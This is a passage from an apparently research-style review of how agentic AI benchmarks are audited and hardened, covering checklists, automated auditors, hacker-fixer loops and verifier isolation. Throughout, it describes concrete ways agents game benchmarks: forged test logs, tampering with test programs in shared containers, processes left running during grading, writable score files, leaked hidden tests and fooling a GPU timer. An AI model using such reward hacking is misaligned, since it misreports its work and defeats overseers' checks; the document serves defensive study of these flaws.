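A benchmark's developers can apply the checklist with the least effort because they already know the design, and they can still change it before anyone relies on the scores. CVE-Bench's developers knew which tasks were hard, so a weak agent's success looked suspicious to them. But developers want to publish, and each flaw they find means more work before they can. They are also likely to repeat a mistaken assumption from building the benchmark when they review it.

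People can be too generous when they fill in a checklist about their own work, even if they care about rigour. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, asks authors to answer questions about their paper and justify the answers. The preprint of *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* marks the question on statistical significance as not applicable, on the grounds that its experiments had no random element. Yet its success rates on CVE-Bench came from running language models, whose results usually vary from one run to the next, and the paper's own checklist for benchmark developers includes reporting confidence intervals.

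Conference reviewers have less of a stake in the result. A conference could require benchmark submissions to include sample data, and encourage reviewers to spend time auditing it instead of judging how original the benchmark is. Sample data would mostly help them find unclear tasks and wrong answers. To find exploits, they would also need the harness and the verifier, since a fault in either can affect every task.

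The obstacle is time, since the benchmark-wide items alone take about six hours under the assumed figures. If a conference received 200 benchmark papers and gave each to three reviewers, the audits would add 3,750 hours of mostly unpaid work. Having only one reviewer per paper do the audit would reduce this to 1,250 hours. Reviewers also get little reward for finding a fault or penalty for missing one, so some would probably do the audit badly.

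Auditors paid by the developer have a reason to be lenient. Independent researchers have more reason to look hard for flaws, because showing that a benchmark is broken makes a good paper, but this may also lead them to exaggerate minor faults. Outsiders may misunderstand the design too. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, deliberately leaves some software uninstalled, and Mohl and colleagues found that automated scanners mistook this for a fault. A person new to the benchmark could easily make the same mistake.

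So far, outsiders have shown little sign of doing this work unprompted. Zhu and colleagues invite anyone to submit assessments, exploits and fixes, but all ten assessments in their table are by their own team.

A sensible division of labour would be for the benchmark's authors to answer every item and for someone independent to recheck the few that could invalidate every score. In the example above, the recheck takes hours rather than weeks, so a conference or funder could realistically pay for it. Automated tools can do part of the per-task work.

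### Private test sets

Keeping a benchmark's tasks private helps keep them out of training data, and earns credit on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the tasks. Zhu's team chose only open-source benchmarks for their ten assessments, which ruled out FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems on their longer list. Their findings therefore don't show whether private benchmarks have more or fewer faults than open-source ones.

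A developer can publish the harness, the verifier and some sample tasks, and keep the rest private. Reviewers can then find faults that all the tasks share, but not mistakes in individual private tasks, and they have to trust that the published tasks are typical.

An auditor could read a random sample of the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many trajectories a reviewer has to read to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% contain a violation, and the same calculation works for tasks. A reviewer who never misses a fault must check 59 tasks and find no faults. One who catches 80% of faults needs to check about 75, which takes about 31 hours at 25 minutes per task. Each person who sees the tasks could leak them, but the developer would then have to replace at most 75 tasks.

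## Automated audits built on flaw classes

Under the assumptions above, one reviewer would need more than five weeks to audit 500 tasks manually, so several research teams have used AI models instead. BenchJack looks for ways to pass a benchmark without doing its tasks. BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit look for validity defects in general, most of which make a task unclear, impossible or unfair. TestJack checks whether work that has already passed should have passed.

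### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack on top of an ordinary coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent works in a sealed container with a copy of the benchmark, and a program leads it through three main stages:

1. Mapping the evaluation. The agent finds out where a run starts, which code computes the score, where the answers are and at which points an agent's output reaches the verifier. It also lists every task, so that later findings can name the tasks they affect.
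2. Scanning for flaws. The agent goes through the eight flaw classes one by one. For each suspected flaw it records the file and line, the affected tasks and one of four severity levels.
3. Building an exploit. The agent writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving anything, and keeps improving it.

In the first two stages, the agent can also use conventional tools that search code for known risky patterns, such as a function that runs text as code. These tools are fast, but they miss many logic errors and weaknesses in models used as judges, because such flaws have no fixed pattern to search for.

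The exploit must run the benchmark through its official entry point, as any other user would. It must use a default or minimal agent, which may not alter the benchmark beforehand, and it may rely only on what a model could see and do in an ordinary run.

### Why a working exploit is stronger evidence than a tick

An exploit is easier to verify than a ticked checklist item, which records what a reviewer concluded from reading the code. Anyone who doubts the exploit can run it and look at the score instead of reading the code again. A run also shows how many tasks a flaw affects and how flaws work together.

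If BenchJack finds no exploit, that is much weaker evidence than if it finds one, because the agent may have misread the code or failed to get the benchmark running.

An exploit also confirms only the flaws it uses. BenchJack reported 219 flaws, but its ten exploits cannot have used all of them. The exploits don't confirm the remaining flaws, which the auditing model reported from reading the code.

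It is also worth checking whether an exploit kept to the rules. One multi-step exploit of WebArena replaced the language model with a stand-in that answered both the agent's calls and the judge's, so it could approve its own work. This works because WebArena sends both kinds of call to the same address. But a model under test would not normally be able to answer for the judge, so the exploit is arguably closer to what Zhong and colleagues call developer-assisted cheating.

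### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks containing about 8,600 tasks in total, from 17 in FrontierSWE to 5,030 in NetArena. BenchJack built a working exploit for each benchmark, and nine of the exploits passed nearly every task without solving any. The exception was the exploit for AgentBench, which combines several unrelated kinds of task. It passed all the database tasks but less than 90% of the tasks overall.

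Most of the 219 flaws affect either a single task or every task in the benchmark. The most common classes are answers shipped with the test, agent input executed by the evaluator, evaluation logic gaps and trust in untrusted output. Isolation failures are rarer but usually affect the whole benchmark. In the table of major flaws behind the ten exploits, isolation failure and trust in untrusted output each appear for four benchmarks, more than any other class. Judge prompt injection and excessive permissions don't appear in that table.

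The number of flaws is a poor measure of how secure a benchmark is, because one flaw can affect every task. Suppose a benchmark of 100 tasks has 20 flaws that each affect a different task and one flaw that affects all 100. Fixing the 20 removes 95% of the flaws but still lets an agent pass every task, while fixing only the benchmark-wide flaw leaves 20 tasks exposed. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the harness and the parts of the verifier that all tasks share.

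### Tools that look for validity defects

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which checks whether the parts of a task agree with each other. A model receives the instruction, the reference solution, the verifier and the environment's settings in a single prompt, along with a list of 14 kinds of defect. The model reports each defect it finds with a severity, a confidence level and the lines of code that support the finding.

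Tu and colleagues first tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from several sciences. In one task, the instruction names one data file and the reference solution reads another. In another task, the instruction asks for a list of drugs in chemical notation, but the verifier checks for the drugs' names. The instruction, solution and verifier each look reasonable alone, which may be why reviewers, including nine subject experts, missed both faults over several rounds. BenchGuard found 12 defects in total, and the ScienceAgentBench team confirmed all of them.

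Individual models found 58% to 83% of those 12 defects. Because the 12 came from BenchGuard's own audit, these figures can be used to compare the models, but not to estimate how many defects all of them miss. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test because experts had independently revised 17 of the 50 tasks in one subset, fixing 24 separate issues. The best single model found 13 of the 24, and five models together found 20. Auditing all 50 tasks with all five models cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

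All five models also reported a problem that the experts had not recorded. In one task, the reference solution leaves out two samples, but the instruction doesn't mention this.

However, the 24 issues provide little evidence about exploits. Twenty-one were missing or ambiguous details in the instructions, and the other three were errors in the reference solutions. BenchGuard's list of defects doesn't include agents reaching the answers or tampering with the scoring. *AgentSuite* describes COBA, a tool that also looks for mismatches between the connected parts of a task.

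Auto Benchmark Audit, by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, works on a much larger scale, covering 168 benchmarks. Each was either cited by at least two of five recent model releases or came from a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025. One agent collects a benchmark's files and puts them into a standard form. A second agent inspects each task, opening files and running commands as needed. The tool found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks, and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. An audit costs about $0.60 per task, or roughly $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

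Audits for validity defects and BenchJack can reach very different results on the same benchmark. Auto Benchmark Audit found major issues in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 85 of 731 in SWE-bench Pro, 5 of 89 in Terminal-Bench, 60 of 369 in OSWorld and 4 of 17 in FrontierSWE. BenchJack's exploits passed nearly every task in all five. Both results can be correct, because a task can have a clear instruction and fair tests while its verifier relies on a file that the agent can change. A low rate of validity defects therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is hard to hack.

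### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of known defects that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are correct. The table uses the strict standard, which requires a finding to identify the same root cause as the known issue. For the last two rows, the standard is instead that a human reviewer must accept the finding.

| Tool | Compared with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
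| Auto Benchmark Audit, with trajectories | Fixes by Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers | 67% (14 of 21) | 58% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Expert revisions of BIXBench | 62.5% (15 of 24) | 50% |
| BenchGuard, same model | Expert revisions of BIXBench | 54% (13 of 24) | 39% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Human review of 56 major findings | Not measured | 73% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, with trajectories | Human review of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified | Not measured | 92% |

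The precision figures in the first three rows are probably too low, because a real defect counts as a false positive if the maintainers or experts had not listed it. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on Terminal-Bench tasks that the maintainers had not changed, and judged eight of the findings correct.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers fixed 21 issues, one of which is described as making cheating possible. Installation files had been left in a task's container, and Auto Benchmark Audit missed this. One case proves little, but the miss is consistent with the tool's definition of a major issue, which mostly concerns whether a competent person could work out what the tests require.

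Recall may also be lower elsewhere. OpenAI's partial audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in about 82 tasks. Auto Benchmark Audit, reading only the task files, marked 21 tasks as having major issues and 36 as having minor ones. Even if all 57 were among OpenAI's 82, the tool would have caught 70% of the 82 and marked only 26% as major. The two audits used different standards, so the comparison is rough.

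### What trajectories add

Auto Benchmark Audit can read trajectories and test results as well as task files. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran it with and without them on eight benchmarks. Including them raised the share of tasks flagged with a major issue by 8.5 percentage points and lowered the share flagged with only minor issues by 2.4 points. The researchers note that the two modes often agree, but when the tool read the task files alone, it rated as major, on average, only 53% of the major issues from the trajectory audits.

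Trajectory audits flagged many tasks that the agent had passed, as well as tasks it had failed. This suggests that the extra findings don't come just from auditors blaming the task when they see an agent fail, since that bias would concentrate the findings on failed tasks.

The benefit of showing auditing models agents' work depends on how much detail the models get. On ScienceAgentBench, Tu and colleagues gave the models the full programs that agents had written, and GPT-5.4 found 10 of the 12 confirmed defects, up from 7. On BIXBench, they added only short summaries of agents' work. One model found 16 of the 24 issues, up from 11, but two got worse, and the five together found 21, up from 20.

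*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that audits individual passing submissions on coding benchmarks. An agent compares the submission with the task instruction and looks for a requirement that the official tests don't check and the submission may not meet. It then writes a test for that requirement, which TestJack keeps only if the reference solution passes it. If the submission fails the test, a second agent checks whether the instruction asks for the tested behaviour, and TestJack rejects the pass only if the agent confirms that it does. Anyone can rerun the failing test, as they can BenchJack's exploits.

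TestJack rejected 34.4% of passing submissions on five benchmarks (1,545 of 4,487). The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though SWE-Marathon had only 28 passing submissions. DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks with hand-written tests, accounted for 80% of the rejections. Without it, the overall rate would be 18.6%.

A rejected pass is not necessarily reward hacking, since the agent may have overlooked a requirement that no test covered. A clearer example of reward hacking involved a DeepSWE test that required one compressed file to be smaller than another but never opened it. A submission met this requirement by cutting off the end of the file, which left it unreadable.

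Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version of TestJack on three of the benchmarks, and this produced the most useful result for a pre-release audit. They first had an agent write extra tests for each task without seeing any submissions. These tests caught only 13.4% of the submissions that the full audit had rejected. They then audited up to three randomly chosen submissions per task in depth and ran the resulting tests on all the others. This raised the share caught to 72.4%, at about 15% of the full audit's cost.

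To find weak tests before release, designers should run some agents on the tasks and examine the solutions that pass. But a reviewer can often find faults in the trust boundary by reading the code, before any agent has run.

### Does the checklist help the auditor?

All ten BenchJack audits used the list of eight flaw classes, so they don't show what the same agent would have found without it. A direct test would compare audits with and without the list, keeping everything else the same.

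Some existing comparisons are informative, although they change several things at once. *BenchShield*'s system found more faults than BenchJack, but the two differ in method as well as categories. Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses three broad categories, found 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues, while BenchGuard, which uses the same model and 14 specific defect types, found 13. This result doesn't suggest that a longer list helps. However, Auto Benchmark Audit can also open files and run commands, which may have made up for its shorter list, and a difference of two issues could be chance.

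TestJack's agent looks for five specific signs, including hard-coded answers and tampering with the harness. It therefore still uses a kind of list, although Yao and colleagues say it catches reward hacking without a predefined set of exploit types.

The best evidence on whether a list of flaw classes helps comes from an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, although it tested attackers rather than auditors. Descriptions of known exploit patterns helped all three models when they saw only the task, and helped GPT-5.6 Sol the most. But when the models had the verifier's source code and no list, they broke nearly every task, so a list could have added little. BenchJack always has the source, so its flaw classes may do more to make the search systematic, or to help weaker models, than to increase the number of exploitable tasks it finds.

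A list might also narrow the search, especially if every finding has to fit one of its classes. To measure both effects, researchers could plant flaws in several benchmarks, some that fit the eight classes and some that don't. They would then run the same model with and without the list, keeping the tools and budget the same, and count the planted flaws it finds in each case.

### Audits of benchmarks that are already public

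Every benchmark in these studies was public before the tool examined it. The studies therefore show that automated audits can detect flaws, but not that an audit before release would have prevented anyone from exploiting them. Prevention would also require designers to run the tool before release, accept its findings and make repairs that last. BenchJack found ways around many of the patches made in response to its own exploits.

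Detection may also be easier on a public benchmark. Wang and colleagues built an exploit for SWE-bench by hand, starting from a public report, so BenchJack's success there was not an independent discovery. An auditing model may also have been trained on online discussions of well-known benchmarks' flaws. Auto Benchmark Audit flagged two SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had publicly criticised. Its auditor did not search the web or look up the related fixes, but the criticism could still have been in its training data.

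In *BenchShield*'s comparison on Terminal-Bench 3, BenchJack identified about half of the recorded faults in general terms. This gives some idea of how BenchJack performs on newer material. Its developers had no chance to tune it on that benchmark, though the benchmark was also public by then.

Benchmark designers have some advantages over an outside auditor. They know what each task is supposed to measure, so they can quickly dismiss a mistaken finding, and they can rerun the audit after every change.

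### False alarms

Human reviewers have to check the findings of an automated audit. In a sample of 56 major findings from Auto Benchmark Audit, reviewers judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. With a sample this small, the true rate of fully correct findings could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 83%.

If the same rates applied to all the flagged tasks, the share with a real major issue would fall from 25.7% to between 19% and 23%. This adjustment is crude because some tasks have several findings, and only one has to be right for the task to have a real issue. The 56 findings also came from 12 prominent benchmarks, and precision may differ on the rest.

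A few of the results look suspicious. The tool reported major issues in 197 of 200 tasks from BenchmarkCards and 115 of 116 from PrefCleanBench. It seems unlikely that so many tasks went wrong separately. Each benchmark may have one fault that affects all its tasks, or the tool may have checked it against the wrong purpose. A reviewer could probably tell which by looking at a handful of tasks.

Tu and colleagues reviewed all 272 BIXBench findings that did not match an expert's revision. They considered 24 to be strong signs of a real inconsistency, and these described five separate problems that several models had reported. The others were not all wrong, since many were warnings about the scoring or about choices in the scientific method that could reasonably go either way. The review took less than an hour, or about 13 seconds per finding. That speed is encouraging, but 13 seconds is not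 long to judge a subtle question of method.

False alarms in an audit can damage a benchmark. The cheaper version of TestJack rejected 1,863 submissions, but the full audit confirmed only 49% of those rejections. On the SkillsBench tasks, the cheaper version rejected 31 submissions and the full audit rejected 10. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to unclear instructions. A test from one submission may check something that the instruction only hints at, and the cheaper version applies that test to every other submission without rechecking whether the instruction requires it. Designers who add such tests to a benchmark without reviewing them could replace overly lenient tests with ones that reject correct work.

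Deliberate design choices can also cause false alarms. For example, automated scanners flagged CORE-Bench's intentionally missing software as a mistake. A designer can avoid some of these alarms by giving the auditor a short note on what is intentional. The note should not say which parts are secure, since the auditor is supposed to check that.

### Faults in the audit itself

An audit can also go wrong without producing any finding that looks strange. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, document this for a different type of audit, which makes small changes to a benchmark's questions and checks whether the score changes only when it should. They tested two open models on five safety benchmarks and recorded the faults in their own software. They sort them into five kinds:

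| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that has no effect | The software wrote new answer labels to a place the scorer never read, so on two benchmarks this change did nothing |
| Misread answers | The software could interpret only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong |
| Scoring that departs from the benchmark's method | A score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype |
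| Wrong error bars | The calculation treated original and changed questions as unrelated, although they came in pairs |
| A metric that doesn't suit the benchmark | The metric rewarded models for changing their answers on a benchmark where a fair model should not change them |

While fixing the first problem in the table, Li and colleagues introduced another fault. Their new scorer searched for two possible verdicts among a model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the scorer defaulted to the more common answer, and changes to the wording appeared to have exactly zero effect. The numbers looked plausible, and the researchers noticed the fault only when they inspected the scorer's raw output.

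None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six quality checks, but none could have, because two of the checks were still only proposals. The result is therefore not evidence about the benchmarks. The study also covers only one case and did not involve AI auditors.

Similar faults could still affect an automated audit. For example, an auditor might inspect a copy of the scoring code that official runs don't use, much as the software in the study changed labels that the scorer never read. BenchJack has some protection against this because its exploits must go through the official entry point, so an exploit aimed at the wrong code would fail. But BenchJack might then report that it found no exploit, and the designer might take that as evidence that the benchmark is secure.

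A designer can test an automated audit by planting a known flaw in a copy of the benchmark and running the same audit on it. If the auditor misses the planted flaw, its clean result for the real benchmark is weak evidence that the benchmark is sound. Finding the flaw shows that the audit examined that part of the scoring, though the auditor could still miss subtler flaws.

Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a log of every fault they find in their own process. Each entry would record how the fault affected the reported numbers, whether it was there from the start or was introduced by a repair, and how the auditors fixed it. For an automated pre-release audit, the log should also record the model, the tool version, the files the auditor read, and whether the auditor ran the benchmark from start to finish.

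## Whether a detected flaw can be fixed

Finding a flaw helps only if somebody can fix it without making the benchmark fail agents that do the work. Wang and colleagues tested repairs on the ten benchmarks they had audited. They gave a coding agent each benchmark's working exploit and list of flaws, and told it to patch the code. They then reran the exploit on the patched benchmark and ran a new BenchJack audit.

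The original exploits stopped working almost everywhere, but the fresh audits found new ones. The table shows how many tasks BenchJack's exploits passed before and after the patches.

| Benchmark | Before | After one round | What the new exploit relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) | Loose matching of short answers |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) | Credit for calling a task impossible without giving a reason |
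| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) | Checks that ran in the agent's container |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) | A test log that the submission could still influence |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) | Submitted code running in the verifier's process |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) | Submitted code running alongside the tests |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) | Administrator rights in a shared container |
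| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) | Administrator rights in a shared container |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) | Hidden labels recoverable from public data |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) | A score file that the agent could write |

The rate fell by more than half on only the first four benchmarks. AgentBench is one of them, but its drop is a poor measure of how well the patches worked. The patches stopped the exploit on all 300 database tasks, and the 135 tasks in the second column are operating-system tasks that the first exploit had not passed.

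Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle on these four benchmarks. After three rounds, all four rates were below 10%, and the rates for WebArena and OSWorld were zero.

BenchJack's earlier exploits guided the repairs, so a different attacker might still succeed where BenchJack found nothing. Wang and colleagues also don't report checking whether honest solutions still pass, and some of the patches suggest this check was needed. One OSWorld patch scores every task as zero if its expected answer comes from the agent's own machine. That removes a real flaw, but an honest agent can't pass those tasks either. A SWE-bench Verified patch rejects any submission that changes certain configuration files, but a genuine bug fix may need to change them.

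### Why a shared environment resists patching

A patch is software that depends on other programs. If it runs in an environment where the agent has just worked with administrator rights, the agent may already have replaced those programs.

One Terminal-Bench patch made the harness print a secret random code before and after the test results and ignore everything outside the two codes. The agent could not guess the code, but it could replace the program that ran the tests, which was in its own container, so forged results appeared between two genuine codes. A FrontierSWE patch searched the container for a clean copy of the program that runs the scoring script, but it could accept a copy that the agent had put there. A SkillsBench patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and the new exploit used bigger files.

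Wang and colleagues call such patches "friction, not walls". They found that the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the verifier read output from a different process, container or user account than the agent's.

SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified are a useful comparison because they score submissions in much the same way. The Pro patches made the evaluation workspace read-only, sent test output to a separate location and cut off the network. The new exploit passed 23% of tasks on Pro, compared with 80% on Verified. On Pro, it passed 171 of the 266 tasks from Python projects (64%) and none of the other 465.

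The predictor is an explanation devised after the fact for ten benchmarks, and it doesn't fit MLE-bench well. The patches moved MLE-bench's private answers out of the agent's container, but the new exploit passed as many tasks as the old one.

### How the hacker-fixer loop works

Zhong and colleagues introduced the hacker-fixer loop in June 2026. It uses three AI agents, called the hacker, the fixer and the solver. The solver attempts the tasks honestly, which neither the attacker nor the defender did in BenchJack's cycle.

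1. The solver tries the unmodified task up to four times. If it never passes, the researchers leave the task out.
2. The hacker tries to pass without doing the work. It gets three attempts, and the later ones start from summaries of the earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop labels the task robust against that hacker and stops.
3. The fixer studies the successful exploit and the verifier's source code, then edits a copy of the verifier to block the exploit. It can also report that the hacker really solved the task, in which case the verifier stays as it was.
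4. The solver attempts the task honestly against the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. Otherwise the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.
5. The hacker attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the results against stronger models. To make up for the weaker model, they let the hacker read the verifier's source for most of the run and let fixers on different tasks share general defences.

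The solver is included because a fixer can always lower the attack success rate by making the verifier stricter. A verifier that rejected every submission would have an attack success rate of zero.

On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved effort by checking patches with the reference solution instead of a solver. The reference solution doesn't use the standard method for loading custom GPU code, although the task's instructions demonstrate it. The fixers blocked that method along with the exploits, and the loop accepted their patches because the reference solution still passed. The final verifier stopped every test attack but also rejected every honest solution.

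The researchers then showed a fixer the legitimate solutions that had failed and had it relax the checks that rejected them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate returned to 98%, and the attacks still failed. But when the researchers relaxed the round-five version in the same way, the success rate of Gemini's unaided attacks rose from 0% to 61%. The round-five version had looked secure largely because its checks were too strict for anyone to pass honestly.

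### Why KernelBench improved more than Terminal-Bench

The main results come from Gemini 3.1 Pro as a blind attacker. It worked unaided in some attacks, and in the "known exploit" attacks it also received a description of an exploit that others had already documented.

| Share of attempts that passed | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, unaided attacks | 76% | 0% |
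| KernelBench, honest attempts | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, unaided attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench, honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

Part of the explanation is that all the KernelBench tasks used share one verifier, so a repair made for one task protects the rest. Zhong and colleagues tested the attacks on a single task. Its final verifier contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own run. Each of the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks has its own tests, so fixers could share defences only for the set-up code around those tests.

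The shared environment probably matters more for the known exploits, because all eight used on Terminal-Bench tamper with the programs or the environment that the verifier relies on. The fixer could change the tests and the container's settings, but the tests still ran in the agent's container. The most successful exploit left a process running after the agent finished, so it was still active during grading. Hardening lowered its success rate only from 87% to 73%. On 92% of the tasks, at least one of the eight exploits still worked after hardening.

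The success rate of unaided attacks fell further because they resemble what the loop's own hacker tries. People had discovered the eight known exploits, and some required ingenuity that the hacker lacked. When Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a hacker that couldn't read the verifier's source, hardening raised the known exploits' success rate from 43% to 51%, excluding solves that a judge found legitimate. They suggest that this kind of attack never came up in the loop, while the patches added more code for the exploits to use.

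Some tasks cannot be fixed by changing the verifier. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so checking it would require access to the underlying storage.

The fall in honest passes from 76% to 65% shows that a solver limits over-restriction but doesn't prevent it. A single honest pass shows only that one solution still passes. In one task, the agent must debug a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compares the model's internal calculations with a reference, which stops agents from just reporting that the model has converged. The test also fails agents that fix the model in a slightly different way, for example by adding a term that discourages extreme values.

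### Separating the verifier first

In the October 2026 follow-up, Zeng and colleagues changed the order of work. Before any hacking or fixing, their system runs the reference solution in a throwaway container and records which files the solution changes. It grades every later attempt in a fresh container, copying over only the listed files. The first list is broad, and the fixer can shorten it later.

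A patch must also meet stricter requirements before it is accepted. A reviewing model checks that the patch hasn't changed what counts as completing the task. The system then replays known honest solutions, all of which must pass. A solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier also attempts the task from scratch.

GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table shows the share of attempts by Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, that passed on each version. A judge removed legitimate solutions from the attack figures.

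| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts | Unaided attacks | Known exploits | Attacker reads the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Loop only | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Separation and loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Separation and loop, no checks on patches | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

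Giving the verifier its own environment (separation) lowered the success rate of known exploits from 95.4% to 18.3% without any patching, while 15 rounds of patching without separation lowered it only to 82.0%. This is the most direct evidence that patches work better once the verifier is separated. The comparison favours separation, though, because all eight known exploits depend on a shared environment. Against unaided attacks, separation and patching were about equally effective alone and much more effective together.

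The last column shows that, with both defences in place, an attacker that could read the verifier still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. Separation barely helped here because the verifier often has to run the submitted code, which can interfere with the tests from within. On one programming task, the first repair limited submissions to a single source file. The attacker then used that file to alter a library function that the tests relied on, and after a further repair it attacked the replacement function.

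Without the checks on patches (bottom row), every attack rate is slightly lower, but more than a fifth of the honest passes disappear. In one case, a patch passed all 11 replayed solutions but left off the list a file that a new honest solution needed. The fresh solver failed, and the fixer put the file back. The checks protected honest passes less well on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

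These figures can't be compared directly with the June ones because the October attackers received all eight exploit descriptions at once instead of one per attempt, and all the tasks were already known to be hackable. June's 0% on KernelBench also applies only to blind attackers. In October, on 53 KernelBench tasks that a different model had hardened, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could read the verifier.

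"Robust" is a weak label for the same reason. The October loop labeled a KernelBench task robust after five repairs, when the hacker had failed three times in a row. Claude Opus 5 then found that the timer measured only work on the GPU, so a submission could do the calculation on the CPU and appear very fast.

### Closing a route and closing a channel

Leaked answers pose a different problem for repairs, because an agent may be able to reach the same information in several ways. Luo and colleagues distinguish two claims a maintainer might make after a repair. Route closure means that replaying the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the protected information. Empirical channel closure means that a stated set of agents and harnesses, given a stated number of fresh attempts, does not reach the information by any route.

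One of Luo and colleagues' repairs, on a SWE-bench Pro task, blocked the recorded exploit but left another one open. In the recorded attempt, the agent had looked up the real fix in the project's version history. The repair removed the fix from the history, and the exploit failed when replayed. However, a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and an agent read it in one of seven fresh attempts. Luo and colleagues then deleted the copy and ran the task again with two models. There was one legitimate pass, and neither model accessed the protected material.

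MLE-bench is a larger example of the same problem. Its patches made the split between training and test data unpredictable, which stopped the original exploit. But the test data kept the row identifiers from the original public competitions, so an agent with internet access could still match the rows and recover the labels.

Replay uses few resources and gives a definite answer, whereas fresh attempts can miss a rarely used route. If one attempt in seven finds the remaining copy, four fresh attempts have a 54% chance of missing it, and a maintainer would need 20 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Searching the environment for the protected material, such as the text of the hidden test, is therefore also worthwhile, though it would miss information that an agent can reconstruct, as on MLE-bench.

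A repair that closes a channel can also lower pass rates without being too strict, because it removes undeserved passes. In another of Luo and colleagues' cases, three models had passed a robot-modelling task by downloading an existing description of the robot. After the repair blocked the network, only one new attempt passed, and it was legitimate. A maintainer has to read the trajectories to tell this from an over-restrictive repair. Luo and colleagues tested their procedure on only three tasks from two benchmarks, so their results are better seen as a demonstration than as a measure of how often repairs leave a flaw exploitable.

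### Fixing isolation before release

Wang and colleagues conclude that designers should build in strong isolation as early as possible instead of adding it later. If they are right, a checklist is most useful at the design stage, when moving the verifier means changing a plan. Moving it after release could mean rebuilding the harness.

The patching results support part of this argument. They show that small repairs rarely make up for missing isolation, so isolation should come first, whether the fixes are made before or after release. They don't show that fixes take much more effort after release. Benchmarks with better isolation may also have had more careful developers, which would make their other flaws easier to patch.

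The October results are evidence against a large technical cost. Zeng and colleagues added separation to existing tasks automatically. The whole process, including the loop, cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task in recorded model fees. At that rate, processing a 500-task benchmark would cost about $725. Both figures leave out some model calls and all staff time.

Automatic separation also doesn't suit every task. Of 241 SETA tasks, 155 passed the checks that followed separation, although some of the other 86 may have failed because the solver was too weak. Separation is easiest when the agent's work is a set of files. A task that requires a running service or a particular state of the whole machine is harder to move into a fresh container. A designer who knows this in advance can ask for a different kind of result.

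The larger burden of a late change probably falls on the people who use the scores. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so someone has to rerun the older models or drop them from the leaderboard.

This suggests that a checklist should ask where the verifier will run before anyone writes the tasks, and ask again before release, because the first answer only describes a plan. It also suggests caution about the Agent-Eval Checklist's fallback of operating system permissions, which offer little protection while the agent has administrator rights. Permissions can help when the verifier has to run submitted code, and in some of Zeng and colleagues' successful repairs that code ran under a restricted account.

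No study has measured how much is saved by building isolation in early. Such a study would need to track benchmarks that had isolation from the start and others that added it later, and record staff hours, lost tasks, rerun costs and remaining exploits. For now, the case for including isolation at the design stage rests on good evidence that it matters and a plausible guess about how much harder it is to add later.

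## Benchmarks reviewed before release and what was found afterwards

Researchers have re-examined several published benchmarks and found faults that the developers' own checks had missed or never covered. The table below compares four benchmarks. Its second column mostly follows a comparison in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the last benchmark listed.

| Benchmark | Checks before release | Exploits found later | Other defects found later |
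|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Human review of each task | Fixes readable in the version history; a forged test log passed all 500 tasks | Serious faults in about 82 tasks |
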